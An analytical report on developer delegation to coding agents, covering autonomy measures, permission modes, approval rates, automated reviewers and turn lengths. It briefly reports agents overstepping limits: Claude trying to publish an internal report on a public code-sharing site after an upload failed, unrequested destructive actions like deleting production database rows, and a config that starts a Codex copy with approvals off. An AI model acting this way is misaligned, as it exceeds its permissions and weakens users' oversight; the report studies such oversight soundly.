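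About a third of the average gap in delegation between Claude Code and chat or Cowork exists because people make different things with Claude Code. The rest exists because people delegate more in Claude Code even when the task is the same. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

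More capable models don't fully explain the difference. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the gap may also reflect developers' intentions, because a developer who already plans to hand over a whole job has good reason to choose Claude Code.

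The main text of the June report compares the products by autonomy score but does not give a new automation share for Claude Code. The 79% from April 2025 describes an early version of the product and its first users, so it is not a current figure.

### Automated work with a person present

In June 2026, Anthropic described automated conversations as those in which Claude completes a task with "little to no input from the user". This description fits directive conversations reasonably well but fits feedback loops poorly, and feedback loops made up more than a third of Claude Code use in April 2025.

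A directive conversation can still involve close supervision, because the five types describe what the user asks for and sends back, and their definitions don't mention permission prompts. A developer in Manual mode could make one request, then read and approve 40 actions without typing anything else. Her session would probably count as directive. Another developer could give the agent three rounds of design advice in bypass mode and leave the room for an hour after each. His session would count as task iteration, a form of augmentation, although he watched almost none of the work.

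Data on Anthropic's own staff show more directly how much agents depend on people, though these staff are not typical, since they build the product and use it heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

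Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that waits 40 minutes for an answer needs a person to continue, but that person may be in a meeting or busy with several other agents. Such work falls between close supervision and none, and the Index would label it automation or augmentation depending on what the person typed on returning.

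## What developers hand over and what they keep deciding

The Economic Index puts each conversation into a single category, which hides who made each decision within it. Anthropic looked at individual decisions instead in its June 2026 study of Claude Code.

### Planning and execution

On average, Anthropic's classifier attributed about 70% of planning decisions and about 20% of execution decisions to users. So in a typical session, the user mostly decided what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude mostly chose the files, code and commands.

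The 70% is an average of session percentages, so a short session counts as much as a long one. Suppose a user makes both of the planning decisions in a short session (100%) and eight of the 20 in a long one (40%). The average is 70%, but the user made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%. If Claude makes a larger share of the planning decisions in long sessions, users' share of all planning decisions is lower than 70%.

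The classifier also can't weigh decisions by importance. Choosing to store customers' card numbers or to skip a minor feature could each count as one planning decision. The classifier can easily miss choices the agent makes by following a common default, because these may leave nothing in the transcript that looks like a decision.

Interviews suggest that developers keep even more control over planning. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a qualitative study of people using agents in 2025, found that all of them set the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. They let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives, but made the final decisions on architecture and technology themselves.

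In Anthropic's data, by contrast, Claude made about three in ten planning decisions. The people studied differ, since many Claude Code users are not programmers, and the definition of a decision may also matter. If Claude proposes an approach and the user types "fine", the user may feel she made the decision, but a classifier could reasonably attribute it to Claude.

Developers have a practical reason to concentrate on the plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), they said a good plan let them stop watching the agent. One said that with a tight enough plan for the architecture and testing, the work could run in "literally one pass, no looping needed". Some had the agent interview them first to find details they had left out. These are developers' own accounts and may favour the runs that went well, but they show how a developer can make most of the planning decisions and supervise very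 little of what follows.

### How much work one prompt sets off

Anthropic also found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, so a typical session of four turns contains about 40. The average fell only to about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The drop from ten to eight actions is surprisingly small. A developer who names the file, the function and the test command has made most of the execution decisions herself, but the agent still has to open the file, edit it and run the test. An action count is therefore a poor measure of who is making the choices.

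The rise to 16 is harder to interpret. An agent that has to work out the approach probably needs to read more of the project first. But people may leave the planning to Claude mainly on large, open-ended jobs, which would take more actions whoever planned them. Users with more task expertise also get more actions from each prompt, so long chains don't necessarily come from vague requests.

About 2% of the 400,000 sessions, or roughly 8,000, averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. About one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

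### Autonomy by activity

Respondents told Wu and colleagues that they kept some tasks for themselves because doing the work was quicker or easier than delegating it, or because guiding the agent took too much effort. Better agents could weaken both reasons. A third reason was the wish to understand a problem or practise a skill. Better agents wouldn't do much to change that, because developers don't get practice by watching an agent succeed.

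For the work they delegated, respondents rated the agent's autonomy in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Wu and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as high autonomy. Testing had the largest share of high-autonomy ratings (53%), followed by documentation (51%). Security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%) had the smallest.

This order fits the division between planning and execution fairly well. A test or a page of documentation usually has a narrow purpose, and a developer can replace a bad one without changing the rest of the program, whereas a bad plan affects everything built on it.

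Respondents disagreed a lot, though, which the averages don't show. Even for testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently.

### What varies between developers

Wu and colleagues then asked whether autonomy depends more on the developer or on the activity. To find out, they divided the variance of the ratings (how widely they spread around their average) into parts.

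In their model, each rating is the sum of the overall average, an adjustment for the developer, an adjustment for the activity, and a remainder. Suppose the overall average is 3.2, one developer tends to rate 0.8 higher than other people, and testing tends to get 0.2 more than other activities. Her predicted rating for testing is then 4.2. If she gives it a 3, the remainder is −1.2. The model estimates how much the two adjustments and the remainder vary across the whole survey.

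| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' general tendencies | 27.6% | 22.7–32.7% |
| Average differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Everything else | 70.3% | – |

A second model, which doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, gave nearly the same result (29% and 2%).

Differences between developers account for about 13 times as much of the variance in ratings as differences between activities do, but variance exaggerates the contrast because it uses squared distances. In points on the rating scale, the typical difference between developers is about 3.6 times the typical difference between activities, which is still a clear gap.

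The model can't separate the possible sources of the 70.3%, because each person rated each activity only once. Part of it is probably noise, since someone who answers 3 today might answer 4 next week. Part may come from circumstances the survey didn't measure, such as how well a project is documented, and part may come from differences in how developers treat particular activities.

The most important possibility is that developers differ in how they treat each activity, because activities could then matter even though they account for only 2.1% of the variance. If half of all developers gave agents a 5 for testing and a 3 for documentation, and the other half did the reverse, both activities would average 4 and activity would account for none of the variance. Yet every developer would change the agent's autonomy by two points depending on the activity.

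So the result supports the narrower claim that a developer's general tendency predicts her ratings better than the average for the activity does. It is still a weak predictor. The model's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.28 between the same developers' ratings for any two activities, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a developer who trusts an agent with tests may well supervise it closely on documentation.

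Some of the 27.6% may also reflect how people use rating scales rather than how they use agents. Wu and colleagues suggest another cause, that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. A developer who wants to supervise a database change more closely than a spelling correction may not bother to switch settings between them.

### What developers at Microsoft would accept

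In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how much autonomy developers are willing to accept, which may differ from how much they grant in practice. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. For each task, three language models then placed the written answers on a five-level scale, and the majority rating was used. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models.

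At the lowest of the five levels, the AI has no role. At the second it only makes suggestions, and at the third it does the work but a developer must approve the result. At the fourth it goes ahead unless a developer stops it, and at the fifth it works with minimal human involvement. In 74% of the 1,535 answers about particular tasks, developers went no higher than the third level. They accepted the fourth level in 10% of answers and the fifth in 16%.

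Developers again kept control of design and planning, where the typical answer allowed the AI only to make suggestions. In coding and bug fixing, the typical answer allowed it to do the work subject to approval. Developers resisted AI most in a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication with colleagues or clients. Several respondents thought that mentoring should be a relationship between people, although an agent might be able to answer a new colleague's questions.

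The two surveys may describe similar attitudes to security, although their results appear to conflict. Security ranked near the bottom for autonomy in Wu and colleagues' survey, but Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers accepted more autonomy in "Quality & Risk" than in ordinary development. That category combines security with testing and code review, so enthusiasm for automated tests could raise the result for the whole category. Respondents in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey were also happy to hand over routine security scans but wanted to keep the security assessment before new code is merged. Delegating that assessment can remove a human check, whereas a routine scan adds an automated one.

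The Microsoft survey also found large differences between individuals. The type of task, respondents' feelings about it, and their experience and attitudes together explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raised this to 49%. The increase is larger than Wu and colleagues' 27.6%, but the method may have inflated it because several of a developer's answers, which averaged between three and four, could come from the same paragraph. For example, someone who wrote that AI could handle tests and bug fixes without help would count as giving two matching answers.

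Choudhuri and colleagues looked for the reasons behind developers' choices at two points on their scale, one of which was the step from the AI suggesting to the AI doing. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let the AI do the work itself, even if they welcomed its advice. One respondent said of code review that approving something "puts my name on it".

At the other step, from required approval to an optional veto, accountability had no clear effect. Developers were less willing to accept an optional veto when they enjoyed a task or saw it as part of who they were, and more willing when the work was demanding. Neither effect was large. If developers accept an optional veto in 26% of answers, a one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly they identify with the task would lower that to about 22%, and the same increase in demands would raise it to about 30%.

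Like the developers who keep tasks for practice, these developers may hold on to work that an agent could do well. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), an earlier survey of 860 Microsoft developers by four of the five researchers, reports that developers consistently separated overhead they wanted AI to absorb from craft they refused to give up. The two studies share a company and most of their authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

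There are other reasons for caution. Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 respondents whose written answers had too little substance, so those who remained probably had stronger opinions. They also asked about the next few years, and some answers may therefore assume better tools than developers have now. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more once people are using an agent. That seems likely, because insisting on approving every result is much harder after thirty prompts in an afternoon than in a survey.

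### Who writes the committed code

Surveys can't show whose code ends up in a project. Baumann and colleagues could measure this in SWE-chat, because their logs trace committed lines back to the agent. They divided sessions into three coding modes:

| Coding mode | Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | At least 99% | 41.1% |
| Collaborative | More than 0% but less than 99% | 33.9% |
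| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% |

The agent's share averaged 55.3%, but most sessions fall at one extreme or the other. Developers in human-only sessions still used an agent, perhaps to explain code, find a bug or manage commits. They could also have retyped the agent's code, making it look human-written, but this seems rare. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 pieces of agent-written code that people had deleted, and 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

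Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the last months of an eight-month period. Some of the increase may come from new participants who already worked this way, so a typical developer's habits may have changed less.

The boundary between the modes also depends on commit size. A developer can write five lines of a 500-line commit by hand and the session still counts as vibe coding, but one handwritten line in a 50-line commit makes the session collaborative.

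Vibe coding appears to account for a much smaller share of lines than of sessions. Baumann and colleagues scanned commits for known security weaknesses and found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in collaborative ones and 0.12 in human-only ones. The overall rate was 0.13. If that figure pools all three modes, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding, because a larger share would have raised the overall rate. In that case, human-only commits must be much larger. Perhaps some contain files copied from elsewhere or generated by other software, which the method may count as human-written.

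### Why authorship does not measure supervision

Authorship records where the lines came from. It leaves out how carefully anyone directed or read them. Three developers could finish the rate-limit job like this:

- The first reads every line, tells the agent to move the request count to a shared database, and has it rewrite two tests. The agent writes all the code, so this is vibe coding.
- The second accepts the first version without reading it. This is also vibe coding.
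- The third doesn't read the code either, but changes the wording of an error message by hand. If the commit is small, this is collaborative coding.

The first developer supervised the agent far more closely than the third, although the coding modes suggest the opposite.

The SWE-chat logs offer some evidence that people supervise vibe coding. Users push back about as often in vibe-coding sessions as in the other modes. Baumann and colleagues also had a language model classify users by their behaviour. The most common type in vibe-coding sessions, at 36.7%, was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and makes precise technical corrections. These labels are rough, since the model matched the researchers' own choice in only 69 of 100 test cases.

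The share of code people keep doesn't show how closely they reviewed it either. Developers committed 65.0% of the lines the agent wrote in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 55.9% in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have produced more suitable code in vibe-coding sessions, or users may have examined it less closely. The higher rate of security weaknesses in vibe-coded work could come from weaker review, but vibe coders may also be building different kinds of software. A single rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts accounted for a third of all the weaknesses found.

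Authorship also doesn't measure what an agent does besides writing code. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat. In a human-only session, an agent could restart a server or delete a folder of old data with nobody watching and still have written none of the committed lines.

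## How often agents act without step-by-step approval

Whether a person approves a shell command before it runs depends on the permission mode and any saved rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives the fullest figures on approval habits, covering Claude Code use shortly before the default changed.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
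| Sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| People who have written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| People who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Permission prompts |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Plans presented for approval |

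Many of the allow-rules are very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives.

Both percentages seem to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, about 97% of the people with a rule had one that permits almost anything, and hardly anyone had only a narrow rule, such as one for the project's test command, which would be a little surprising. If the percentages are instead shares of the people with a rule, about 24% of users had a very broad one. Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

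### Why the shares cannot be added

The 49.5% and the 62% both count people, and the groups overlap. If both figures describe the same population, at least 11.5% of users are in both groups, and between 62% and 100% are in at least one. The 62% also has no time limit, so someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as someone who uses bypass mode every day.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. It is also based only on the mode in which each session starts, and users can switch modes partway through with a keystroke.

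The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts developers see, and some settings and rules remove prompts. Suppose a developer runs four sessions, and the agent attempts 100 actions in each. One session is in bypass mode and shows no prompts. In each of the other three, 60 actions need no approval, 20 fall under an allow-rule and 20 trigger a prompt. She approves 58 of the 60 prompts she sees, or 97%, but those 58 approvals cover only 14.5% of the 400 actions.

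### Prompts and plans

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively. Its earlier figure was 93%, so rejections fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or better models may be proposing fewer bad commands.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a rate that boredom can't explain. An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence of inattention. Its 1,053 paid testers, working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands shown to them, while auto mode blocked 89%.

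Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject permission requests, probably in part because plans are easier to judge. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and covers the choices developers most want to make themselves. It also appears only once or twice in a job, while permission requests can appear dozens of times.

But a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject the whole plan because of one. If a plan contains 16 choices and the user independently finds each one acceptable 97% of the time, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. A user could therefore pay equal attention to plans and prompts and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision, while rejecting a command is more likely to mean that something looked wrong.

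The 39% does show that people read many plans closely enough to object, which the 97% can't show for prompts. This makes plans a promising place for human review, though they don't cover everything an agent may do. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A plan approved beforehand would probably not have mentioned that site, because Claude turned to it only after the upload failed.

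### Careful review of code and of actions

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

The same developers seem to be lax about several types of action. If the seven answers were unrelated, about 81% of respondents would be lax about at least one type, even at a rate of 21% for each. The researchers point out that approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, since some actions are familiar or carry little risk.

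Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The survey is too small to establish whether this gap is real. Careful reviewers' odds of often approving actions this way could plausibly be anywhere from less than half those of other developers to about 40% higher.

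Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Inspecting diffs was a partial exception. Developers who did so were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
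- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check, but cautious developers may simply be more likely both to read diffs and to review an agent's actions closely. Only six of the 76 links tested in the study between a review practice and a type of action were statistically significant. In one of the six, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review, the opposite of the pattern in the other five.

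The survey found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by checking actions more closely or adding safeguards. Higher autonomy was associated with less scrutiny in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type. Safeguards, such as restricted access or an extra human review of risky changes, showed no significant link with autonomy in any of 110 combinations.

The correlations with scrutiny were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). They may exist partly by definition, because approving without close review is one way to give an agent autonomy. But autonomy in documentation and research was not significantly correlated with approval habits, so the two questions probably don't measure exactly the same thing.

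Most respondents (63%) required approval or a warning before risky actions, the most common safeguard. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. Many developers therefore rely on a check they often don't perform properly. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so few would have a routine way to catch a bad approval later.

Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The second group contained only 46 people, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. The gap may exist partly because people who give agents more freedom see more go wrong. Developers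 in safety-critical work also reported less scrutiny.

### Codex, Cursor and Copilot

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files a command can change and blocks network access. It asks for approval when an action needs to go beyond those limits. The Auto-review setting sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. Routine actions inside the sandbox do not go through this review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

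Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In the manual setting, a person would have seen all 720 requests, which fits the researchers' estimate that Auto-review stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

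Even a Codex user who reads every approval request therefore sees only about 7% of the agent's actions. In Manual mode, Claude Code requests approval for many routine edits and commands that Codex can carry out in its sandbox without approval, so the two tools' approval rates cover different kinds of requests.

OpenAI has seen workarounds similar to those in Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off.

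By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the small units of text a model processes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Its share of sessions could be well below half, because long runs use more tokens and are also the runs in which frequent approval prompts cause the most trouble.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a sandbox. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in it, and that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Some of the remaining requests may have run without manual approval, because users can save allow-rules or let the agent run everything.

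Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* also describes overly broad rules, such as one for "find", a search command that can delete files and start other programs too. Cursor later added its own Auto-review mode. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, actions on the user's list run immediately, others run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier decides what to do with the rest.

Haugland, and Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that users stop inspecting requests carefully as they approve more of them. This claim is plausible, and the experiment with paid testers supports it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all offer features that replace manual approval, so they have a reason to emphasise its weaknesses.

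In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58.9% of respondents used GitHub Copilot's agent mode, second only to Claude Code. The survey asked developers about approval across all their agents together, so it can't show whether they supervise Copilot differently from other agents.

### Safeguards on the API

In its February study of customers' own agents, Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but this is a much looser standard than approving the action, since it could include cases where someone only gave the agent instructions.

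The 73% figure is an upper bound because the classifier tends to overcount human involvement. The same error can inflate the 80% figure, which includes human approval as a safeguard, so Anthropic treats 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. But as an estimate of all safeguards, 80% could also be too low, because a customer's software may contain protections that don't appear in the transcript.

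Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of nearly a million. The risk also grows with the number of actions in a job. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would contain none and some would contain several.

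### What a change of default does to the figures

Before August, new users of Claude Code started in Manual mode, so most people who used auto-approve in that period had chosen to give the agent more freedom. Experienced users auto-approved more often, perhaps partly because people took time to change the setting.

Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. Users who had set their own default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch, and Anthropic does not change organisation-managed defaults. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

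The measured auto-approve rate could now jump even if nobody chose a different setting. Suppose 25% of sessions used to start in bypass mode and 75% in Manual mode. If four-fifths of those Manual sessions belong to people who never touch the setting, the new default moves 60% of all sessions to auto mode, and the share without step-by-step approval rises from 25% to 85%. After the change, the number of people who switch back to Manual mode or go further and choose bypass mode is more informative than this rate.

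Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. A developer with a blanket rule for Python therefore gains a check when she switches to auto mode, but a simple auto-approve rate would count the switch as giving the agent more autonomy.

Auto mode also changes what the approval rate measures. It falls back to manual approval after repeatedly blocking actions, so the remaining prompts are likely to concern more doubtful actions. If users approved only 80% of these prompts, they would not necessarily have become more careful.

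The classifier's blocks are also hard to interpret. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have contained at least one block. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode works, but false alarms alone could produce a similar number. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session in which it checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

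Some people have little say in which mode they use. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Auto mode is also the default within Anthropic, which helps explain its high usage there. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic staff, almost everyone at the company uses it.

Product design can also change a setting without the user clearly deciding to change it. Cursor's documentation listed Auto-review as the default by June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that an "Enable Auto-review" box was already ticked when the agent asked to run a command. Approving that one command could change the setting everywhere. A reply acknowledged that this did not make consent clear enough.

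### The claim of 25% more pull requests

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto-mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that other developers can review before the changes are added to a project. The company does not explain its method or say whether it compared different people or the same people before and after they switched.

If the comparison was between different people, self-selection could explain the whole result, because auto mode was optional at the time. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a month and light users ship five, whatever mode they use. If half of auto-mode users but only a fifth of other developers are heavy users, the two groups average 7.5 and 6 pull requests a month. Auto-mode users would then ship 25% more, even though the mode has no effect.

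In data from Cursor, 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. People who run several agents at once have more to gain from fewer approval prompts, and they would probably produce more pull requests in any mode.

The number of pull requests also doesn't show how useful they are. About a third of one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of at least 12 turns. But developers merged 59% of the pull requests from the longer conversations, down from 67% for the one-turn conversations.

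Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's comparison of harm in real use, because users may have chosen Manual mode for riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. The result also depends on what the safety systems flag, since flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage.

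Auto mode may still increase output, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can finish sooner. The change of default on 14 August allows a better test, because it moved many Pro, Max and Team users to auto mode without their choosing it, while auto mode remained optional for Enterprise users. Anthropic could compare how pull requests changed in the Team and Enterprise groups after that date, counting everyone whether or not they kept the new default. The groups differ in other ways, but this comparison would remove much of the self-selection.

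## How long agents run before anyone steps in

An agent that doesn't need approval for each step can keep working until it finishes the job or somebody interrupts it. In practice, most runs end within a minute or so.

Anthropic measures this as turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops. It may stop because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic doesn't list permission prompts as a reason for stopping, so a 20-minute turn in Manual mode could include dozens of approvals.

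| Source | Median turn | Other long turns | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February study | About 45 seconds | – | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code only | About 20 seconds | 90th percentile: under 1.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 95th percentile: 8 minutes; 99th: 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

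Baumann and colleagues calculated their 55-minute figure from data pooled over January to September 2026. The median turn length in SWE-chat also stayed about the same over those months, while the length of the longest turns fluctuated.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found longer turns than SWE-chat. It analysed about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, mostly for research on computer systems. The average request took 4.3 minutes, and a tenth of requests took more than 6.4 minutes. A few long turns usually pull an average well above the median, but the cutoff for the slowest tenth was also much higher than in SWE-chat. This may be because research on computer systems involves more slow experiments.

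The sources may also define the start of a turn differently. Coding agents send themselves automatic reminders and instructions, which can be logged as user messages. In the Claude Code sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote only about three-quarters of the "user" messages. If a researcher counts an automatic reminder as a new prompt, a 40-minute turn with a reminder halfway through becomes two 20-minute turns.

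### One session in 250

A typical session in Anthropic's June study had roughly four turns. At that length, one turn in 1,000 is one session in 250, assuming no session has two such turns. A developer who runs five sessions a day would have one such turn about every 50 days. SWE-chat has nearly 13 prompts per session, which would make it closer to one session in 80. Some developers probably have these turns every week and most never have one.

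### How newcomers move the tail

A percentile depends on everyone in the sample, so it can change even if nobody works differently. Suppose users run a million turns a week, and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million turns, none longer than 45 minutes, the same 1,000 long turns make up only 0.05% of the total, and 45 minutes becomes the 99.95th percentile.

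With two million turns, the 99.9th percentile is the duration that 2,000 of them exceed. If 2,000 of the original users' turns lasted longer than 35 minutes and none of the new users' turns did, Anthropic's published figure would fall from 45 to 35 minutes, even though the original users had not changed their habits.

Claude Code's user base did double between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic suggests that this contributed to the decline, as did people returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Elsewhere in the study, Anthropic gives the 99.9th percentile as about 42 minutes, so the decline seems to have been smaller than in the example. That could be because new users ran fewer turns than existing ones, or because a few of them ran long turns too.

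According to the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's chart shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The newcomers had not left, so a rebound would suggest that the new model, or what people did with it, also affected the longest turns. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and Anthropic published the chart on 18 February, so it includes less than three weeks of data from after the release.

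A changing mix of users could also have affected the earlier rise. Claude Code was growing quickly in the autumn, and if most newcomers ran short turns, they would have lowered the 99.9th percentile. In that case, existing users' longest turns may have grown more than the published figures suggest. But if the few people who run very long turns came to account for a larger share of all turns, the percentile could have risen without anyone running longer turns than before. Anthropic could separate these effects by following the same users over time.

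### Why longer does not always mean more autonomous

Turn duration also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic offers a mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast. If an agent spends half of a 45-minute turn generating text and half running tests, the faster mode shortens the turn to 31.5 minutes, even though the agent does the same work with the same autonomy.

Agents can also split a job among subagents, other agents that the main one starts and directs. Four ten-minute tasks take about ten minutes in parallel instead of 40 in sequence. In SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

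Turns take longer when tasks are harder, but also when the agent has to wait for its tools. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls lasting more than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. According to SyFI, the website for their logs, this waiting counts towards the duration of a request. An agent that starts a 30-minute test suite and reads the result may therefore have a longer turn than one that redesigns half a program.

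Run times can differ widely between products on the same tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in Codex on rebuilding existing programs in a sealed-off test environment. Claude took 85 minutes on average and Codex took 17.5, but their work passed similar shares of the tests (65.1% and 60.5%). If duration were the measure of autonomy, Claude would count as nearly five times as autonomous as Codex on these tasks.

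Some of these effects lengthen turns and others shorten them, and Anthropic says it can measure only the net result. A flat median could mean that developers delegate the same small jobs as before, or larger jobs to faster agents. The February series also covers only interactive sessions, so when a developer moves a two-hour upgrade from her terminal to a nightly schedule, one of the longest turns drops out of the data even though the agent now works with less supervision.

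### Whether the longest turns matter

Anthropic's headline result concerns 0.1% of turns. The other 99.9% mostly stayed the same over that period, and the median barely changed, so the result is arguably weak evidence about ordinary use.

Anthropic looks at the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses, which is a sound reason, and because it thinks they show where autonomy is heading. Long turns are also important despite being rare, because a 45-minute turn takes as much time as 60 median turns and gives the agent far more chances to make a mistake that nobody notices. They may well be the right turns to study when designing safeguards.

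The second part is a forecast that ordinary users will follow the heaviest ones to long runs, and SWE-chat gives it little support so far. If they were doing so, the median should eventually rise, but it stayed fairly stable through September 2026. SWE-chat was adding new projects throughout, which could have masked a change among long-standing users. Faster models could also have masked a change.

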